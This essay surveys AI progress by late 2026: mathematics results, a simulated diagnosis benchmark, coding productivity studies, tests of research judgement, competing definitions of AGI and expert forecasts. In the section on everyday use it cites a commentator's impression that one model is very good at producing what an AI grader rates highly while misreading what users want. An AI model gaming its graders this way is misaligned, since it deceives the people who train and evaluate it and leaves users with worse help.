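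The hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers are spaced. One of OpenAI's October results had already proved a weaker version. The weaker version implies that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$, and the full hypothesis reduces this limit to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, the limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million, respectively.

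Famous cases can mislead, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't quite the same as its importance or difficulty, and they favour problems with well-known names in large fields. But the ranking is less open to cherry-picking than a list of AI's best results.

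By this measure, there was clearly a step change. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so at the earlier average rate, the progress made in those six months would have taken more than three decades. This exceeds the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for technologies such as the telegraph cable. However, as with other all-or-nothing measures, the underlying skill may have improved more gradually.

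One possible explanation is that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The number 9, for example, refutes the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime. A computer can try millions of candidates, and a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim. Proving that something holds for every number requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases. If AI's success came mostly from trying candidates, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

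Higher scores don't carry over to real work. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share of counterexamples for OpenAI's October results, 78 of 372, or 21%.

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and it supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42%. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing for ChatGPT's Pro service. They very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000,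 which is cheap for solving a major problem, even after adding the cost of ten failures for each success.

At that rate, a mathematician with one particular problem to solve would still fail most of the time. Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's job. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not "theorems, by themselves." In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results but expected some to follow once people, or AI models, had understood the new ideas. The proofs are real mathematical work, but how much others use them will depend partly on the slower work of understanding them.

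### Diagnosis in simulated cases

In medicine, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, discuss the findings and decide on a diagnosis. They also weigh the cost of each test against what it is likely to reveal. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, whose questions already contain the relevant facts.

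The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in the first row could use textbooks and search the internet. Park (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that physicians without such help got 22% right. The lack of help may explain why MAI-DxO's lead looked larger in an earlier announcement. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that the first version of MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of such cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. Its accuracy hardly changed between the two announcements, but the second included a fairer comparison with physicians.

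The physicians were generalists working alone, but hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, which the study did not test. Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that much of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from the underlying language models, and that the simulated panel added a further gain. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that progress in general-purpose models carries over to diagnosis, at least on written test cases.

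A written case also leaves out much of the work. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for the results. A journal chooses its cases because they are unusual, whereas most people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 such patients have a rare disease. A system that detects nine of them, but also suspects the disease in 2% of the others, will raise about 200 false alarms. A test made up entirely of rare diseases can't measure how often such false alarms occur. The emergency cases are a better guide here, and MAI-DxO's lead was smaller on them.

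EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not show whether patients would be better off. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until results are available, the evidence supports using the system to suggest diagnoses that a doctor may have missed, but not to replace the doctor.

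### Faster programmers, slower releases

In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers as they did 246 tasks from their regular work on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust surveys of how much AI helps, including staff polls at AI laboratories.

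METR started a follow-up later that year and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. The estimates were probably too low, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those may be the tasks where it helps most. Their reluctance to work without AI is also some evidence that the tools had become more useful, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

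Larger studies in 2026 found big increases in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise, which suggests that obvious mistakes did not become more common. But developers can meet a numerical target partly by splitting the same work into smaller changes.

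According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck can produce this result. If writing code takes up a share $c$ of the work on a release, and AI makes that part $s$ times as fast, the whole release becomes faster by a factor of

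$$\frac{1}{(1 - c) + c/s}$$

Suppose a release takes ten days, with 3.6 days for writing code and 6.4 for deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. An increase of 180% makes writing 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 1.3 days, and the whole release takes 7.7. The team can now make 30% more releases a year. Even if the code took no time at all to write, the gain would be only 56%. (The 3.6 days is chosen to fit the result, and real teams vary.)

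The remaining stages may also get slower as reviewers face a growing queue of changes. If so, the remedy is to speed up reviewing, and a model that writes code even faster would make little difference. Another possible reason for the disappointing number of downloads is that people have limited time to try new programs, however many are made.

Security research shows a similar gap. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the discovery of software flaws sped up in 2026, but generally less for more severe flaws. The number of flaws attackers were known to be using grew much more slowly still. AI was credited in most of the additional reports for the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL, but in only a small share of those for Firefox and Microsoft's products.

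### Choosing what is worth doing

A programmer can test code by running it, but a researcher may not know for years whether a project was a good choice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make such choices in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

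Even the experts often disagreed. Before discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and after dropping the judgements that researchers were less sure of. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference for these pairs 77% of the time.

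The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing, though clearly below the human estimate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, despite being among the best models on general tests of agents. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% may be bad luck, but the rerun showed no sign of improvement.

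When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it, even though a proposal can answer a question exactly and still be a poor use of a year. On 74 pairs drawn from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

The test may also underestimate what models can do. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 had used very few tokens and couldn't search the web. In another test, *TastyBench*, models had to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the test's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research. In both tests, it is hard to establish a right answer to compare the models' answers with.

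Weak judgement can also affect everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. These are one commentator's impressions, although most of the user feedback Mowshowitz collected was also negative.

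### Does ease of checking explain the pattern?

The gains have carried over best to mathematics, where results are easiest to check, and least to choosing research projects, where checking is hardest. Easy checking supplies rewards for training and lets people discard a model's failures. OpenAI's model produced results on only 9% of its problems, but this was still a major success because mathematicians and Lean can identify the valid proofs. If only 9% of a model's research proposals were any good, someone would have to carry out about eleven projects to find one worth doing, or rely on experts who often disagree.

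This explanation fits the results in programming less well. Code is fairly easy to test, and models have become very good at writing it, yet releases rose much less than coding activity. The ability did carry over to real work, but other stages of software development limited its effect. In medicine, a diagnosis is easy to mark when the case comes from a journal that prints the answer, but a doctor in a clinic may never find out whether a patient who didn't return got better or went elsewhere.

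Models can also improve at skills that no program checks, such as writing olympiad proofs in ordinary language, as Deep Think did, and designing evaluations for METR. Progress may therefore be slower, but still possible, on work that has to be judged rather than checked by a program.

The comparison between mathematics and research judgement is not quite fair either. OpenAI used hours of computing on each mathematical result, while Fable 5 judged each pair of proposals after very little reasoning. A better test would give a model several hours and access to a library for each pair, fund both projects, and compare the model's choices with their results. That would take years, and the same delay is why developers have so few examples of good judgement to train on.

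## Is the field on a path to general intelligence?

By late 2026 AI models had helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, yet most models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals. A system with these strengths and weaknesses could be close to general intelligence or could lack something basic. Part of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means.

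The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first appeared in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. People have since defined AGI in many ways, but few of the definitions are precise enough to score a system against.

### Levels of performance

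In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine earlier definitions of general intelligence before proposing their own. They rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, because it often shows only how easy people are to fool. They also rejected definitions that require consciousness or a brain-like design, because in their view only what a system can do should count. They considered physical skills to make a system more general, but did not require them.

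Their scale rates a general system by how well it does on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills:

| Level | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
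| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means that a model is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1. These chatbots were competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at mathematics or getting facts right. The researchers thought Level 2 came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

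The framework doesn't define "most", and a system's level can depend on what it means. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system beats 99% of skilled adults on 60 of them but only 20% on the other 40. The system is at Level 4 if "most" means more than half, but at Level 1 if it means at least three-quarters. Current models perform unevenly enough across tasks for the definition to affect their level.

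*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is also no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves both largely to Google DeepMind, whose own systems the scale would rate. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats a system as either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they use five degrees of generality instead.

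### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who have often disagreed about neural networks. The paper scores AI systems on ten abilities, worth 10 points each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists derived from a century of data on which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

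| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The storage tests include tasks such as summarising the end of a draft novel that the user shared the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier that week. GPT-5 scored zero on all of them.

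A total can hide a gap like that. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and none for storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores assumes strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, because each scored zero on at least one ability. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 49%, while its total would have risen only from 57 to 58. Neither number is a good summary, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores.

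These scores date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 got no credit for working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is much of what the ARC-AGI-3 games require. Memory storage is harder to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and document search as workarounds that hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. An agent that keeps excellent notes in files might therefore count as having a memory under Burnell's framework but not under Hendrycks's.

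Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten abilities, which includes attention, social cognition and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because existing tests cover several of the ten abilities poorly.

### One set of systems, several answers

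Two other definitions mark the loosest and strictest ends of the range. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...".

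| Definition | Did the best systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, and so did those of 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 2 | Arguably, depending on the tasks and on what "most" means |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 points | Almost certainly not, because of memory and vision |
| OpenAI's charter | No. None of the six models in Epoch AI's office test met the standard for an employee, and much paid work is physical |

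So two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A more substantial disagreement is about what will happen next.

### Present methods and automated research

Some people think current methods, with more compute, will be enough to reach general intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense. He had a commercial interest in saying so and did not publish the plan.

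The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who for years expected a longer wait, has given a more detailed argument. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

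Results in mathematics caused much of the change. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel credits such results to the models' enormous persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields. The essay concedes that models have not shown they can ask deep new questions, but argues that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians mostly want to understand something, while an AI company can use any method that makes training cheaper or models better.

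The transformer is one of Patel's examples. Before Google's 2017 paper, several researchers had identified attention as a way to process long texts in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas into the transformer two years earlier. A system that tried every promising combination might find many such improvements.

The transformer also illustrates a difficulty with the argument. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over older networks was modest at small scale and grew with compute. A small experiment may therefore mislead researchers about how a design will perform in a large training run, whereas the validity of a proof does not depend on the size of the computer that checks it. This makes AI research only partly checkable, and the most informative checks require a lot of compute.

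In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls the idea that today's models can already do every office job "totally wrong", because they still lack basic learning abilities that human employees have. The bet is that AI will become good enough at AI research to help develop those abilities before it has them itself.

### New ideas

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks language models will never reach general intelligence. He left Meta to start a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI aims to build "world models", which predict the result of each possible action so that a machine can compare plans before it acts.

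MuZero learned such a model for games. Learning one of the ordinary world from video is much harder, as LeCun acknowledged in an interview published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's solution is to predict an abstract description instead of the picture. When a glass falls off a table, the model should predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land.

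LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. If a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. That is more than the 90 trillion bytes a language model gets from training on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes send is repetition. A minute spent looking at a wall produces 120 megabytes and teaches a child almost nothing. Children born blind also develop general intelligence, so vision can't be essential to it. They still touch things, move about and learn what their actions lead to, so LeCun's claim about learning from the world can still stand if it doesn't depend on vision.

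Richard Sutton's objection concerns goals. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so it gets no feedback in ordinary use when it is wrong. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on checked answers partly does this, but this training normally stops when the developer releases the model.

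Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, offered a third diagnosis in November 2025. He told Patel that models generalise much worse than people do, and that this explains why they excel at tests and then make silly mistakes in use. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every trick, but may do worse in a career than a talented student who practised for 100. He thought 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns like a person.

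All three think general intelligence is achievable, but they disagree about which idea is missing. Their disagreement is a reason for some caution about each proposal, though it doesn't make the shared criticism wrong.

### A normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus less on when AGI will arrive than on how fast AI will change society. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution.

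They distinguish between researchers inventing a method, companies turning it into products, and people and organisations learning to use those products. Training, regulation and reorganisation limit the speed of the last stage. If AI discovered a promising drug tomorrow, for example, clinical trials would still take years.

In July 2026 Narayanan said this account was right "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November he and Kapoor had founded an organisation to study the question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and want to redesign institutions such as drug testing so that they are less of a bottleneck.

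This position is compatible with either of the others. A laboratory could build a system in 2028 that scores 100 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and hospitals could still take twenty years to reorganise around it. Whether that system would count as AGI in the meantime depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues count a system as AGI once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. Someone who measures AGI by the share of jobs it has taken over would not count it until workplaces such as hospitals had adopted it.

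### The monkey and the moon

Probability helps explain Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, which is like thinking that a monkey climbing a tree is on its way to the moon. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that present methods lead to general intelligence, then learns that a program has won at chess. If they think such a win was 90% likely if the methods lead to general intelligence and 80% likely if they don't, their estimate should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Deep Blue's win was weak evidence of this kind, since methods that don't lead to general intelligence could easily have produced it.

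A system that can do many tasks is better evidence that the field is on the right route than one that does a single task very well. Suppose a single model, with no new engineering, starts to translate, write programs and diagnose illnesses. If this was 90% likely on the right route and only 30% likely on a wrong one, the same person should move from 50% to 75% confidence that the route is right. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

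A sceptic can answer that the web contains translations, programs and medical textbooks, so a model trained on it may have learned each skill separately. Its breadth would then reflect that of its training data. It is harder to explain transfer this way, because transfer means success at tasks the data did not cover. The ARC-AGI-3 results are therefore more relevant here than another high exam score, although developers may have trained their models on similar games.

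Patel's argument largely avoids the fallacy. It assumes that a better language model can do AI research, and that research may lead to a quite different route to general intelligence, so the model itself need not be a step on the way. A narrow tool can help achieve a larger goal. The Apollo engineers, for example, used computers with no general intelligence. But Dreyfus's objection still applies to the inference from success in mathematics to success in AI research.

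### Learning on the job

Most people in this debate agree that current models do not learn from months of work as an employee does. They disagree about how hard that will be to fix. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects such limitations to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. Sutton and Sutskever think fixing them requires a different way of learning.

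The sceptics' record on this point is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that relying on long inputs would fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, though the models work much faster and may not need to remember a week's worth of events. Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted that no system would reach 100 points within a year, which still looks right.

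A useful experiment would place an agent in a company for six months alongside new hires and count how often each repeats a mistake after being corrected. If the agent's repeated mistakes fell as fast as the employees', Sutton's case would be much weaker, particularly if the agent used only ordinary notes and fixed weights. If agents stopped improving after the first few weeks whatever memory system they had, Patel would have reason to return to the earlier, longer forecast.

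### Work that a program can't check

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected all the papers that leading agents produced. The results date from about July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

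Patel replies that a model may not need good taste if it can try enough ideas. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is the company's own count, and "leading" a piece of work doesn't necessarily include deciding that it was worth doing.

Some sceptics' expectations have already proved wrong. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks that would show general intelligence. One was to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do for some research-level results. They are also much closer than they were to completing another, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Two more, understanding a film and understanding a novel, are hard to grade, so it is unclear whether models have passed.

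Kapoor and colleagues would have to revise their view if reviewers who didn't know which papers came from agents began to accept them at the same rate as human papers. An AI-invented concept that mathematicians adopted would be even stronger evidence, since Patel concedes that models have not yet produced one. But if several more generations of models prove harder theorems and reviewers still reject their papers, that would suggest the two skills are largely separate.

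### Physical skill

Marcus's remaining task was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and robots are still well short of it. LeCun makes a similar point about driving. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网, 2026). He accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but said that understanding the real world had proved far harder for machines than understanding language.

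A teenager who learns to drive in a few hours has already had sixteen years of experience with moving objects, so those hours are more like fine-tuning than learning from scratch. LeCun would agree, since he wants machines to get that earlier experience from video.

Yann LeCun's forecasts have a mixed record. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In April 2026 he called language models "completely helpless" in the physical world (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field*, 2026). By November a general-purpose language model could control a simulated humanoid more often than not, which is unreliable but not helpless. But his caution about self-driving cars has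 held up much better than the carmakers' promises for 2020.

LeCun said in October 2025 that language models would be obsolete within five years and that world models would replace them (The Financial News, 2025). People may still disagree in 2030 about whether he was right, because developers already train language models on images, and a model that learned from both text and video could count as either kind. A clearer test would be whether developers can build a robot that does housework in unfamiliar homes, and whether they do it by extending a language model or by building something else.

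None of this is necessary for AGI under the definitions of Morris and Hendrycks. It would matter indirectly if some kinds of understanding can only come from acting in the world, which Morris and colleagues do not rule out.

### Compute and data

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts a different part of Patel's argument. Forecasts of rapid progress usually rely on a "software-only singularity", in which AI finds better and better methods while the stock of chips and human-made data stays roughly fixed. For these forecasts to hold, the acceleration has to keep compounding through many tenfold gains in efficiency before it runs out. Erdil gives the example of ten years of progress in six months, twenty times the normal pace, and thinks the evidence is too weak to make such acceleration likely.

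A laboratory could test this directly by holding its research compute constant for a year. If its models kept improving as fast as before, Erdil's doubts would be much weaker. No company has an incentive to try this, but a chip shortage could create similar conditions. If progress slowed whenever the supply of chips did, Patel's dates would look too early.

Warnings about a shortage of training data have partly come true. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. Developers did move much of their effort to reinforcement learning and generated data. But abilities did not level off as a result, at least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark new practice problems. The warning may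 still apply to subjects where a computer can't mark the answers.

### Surveys and forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before.

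Wording also had a large effect on the answers in the 2023 survey. Other respondents estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so this milestone should not come long after the one for tasks, but the two forecasts were 69 years apart, which makes it hard to take either date literally. The change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same.

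In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about the method, not the date, so the result doesn't show that experts consider AGI distant, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Someone who expected the necessary new idea within a year would also have answered "unlikely". It is also unclear whether reasoning models, which were very new at the time, counted as a current approach. All these surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, and the respondents may think differently now.

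Some individual forecasts are more recent. In the November 2026 discussion with Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The gap is smaller than their reputations suggest, since evidence four times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's would move someone from 20% to 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that is a different milestone from Patel's, which is AI experts in every field by 2030, and it is harder to reach if it includes physical work.

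Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated by then.
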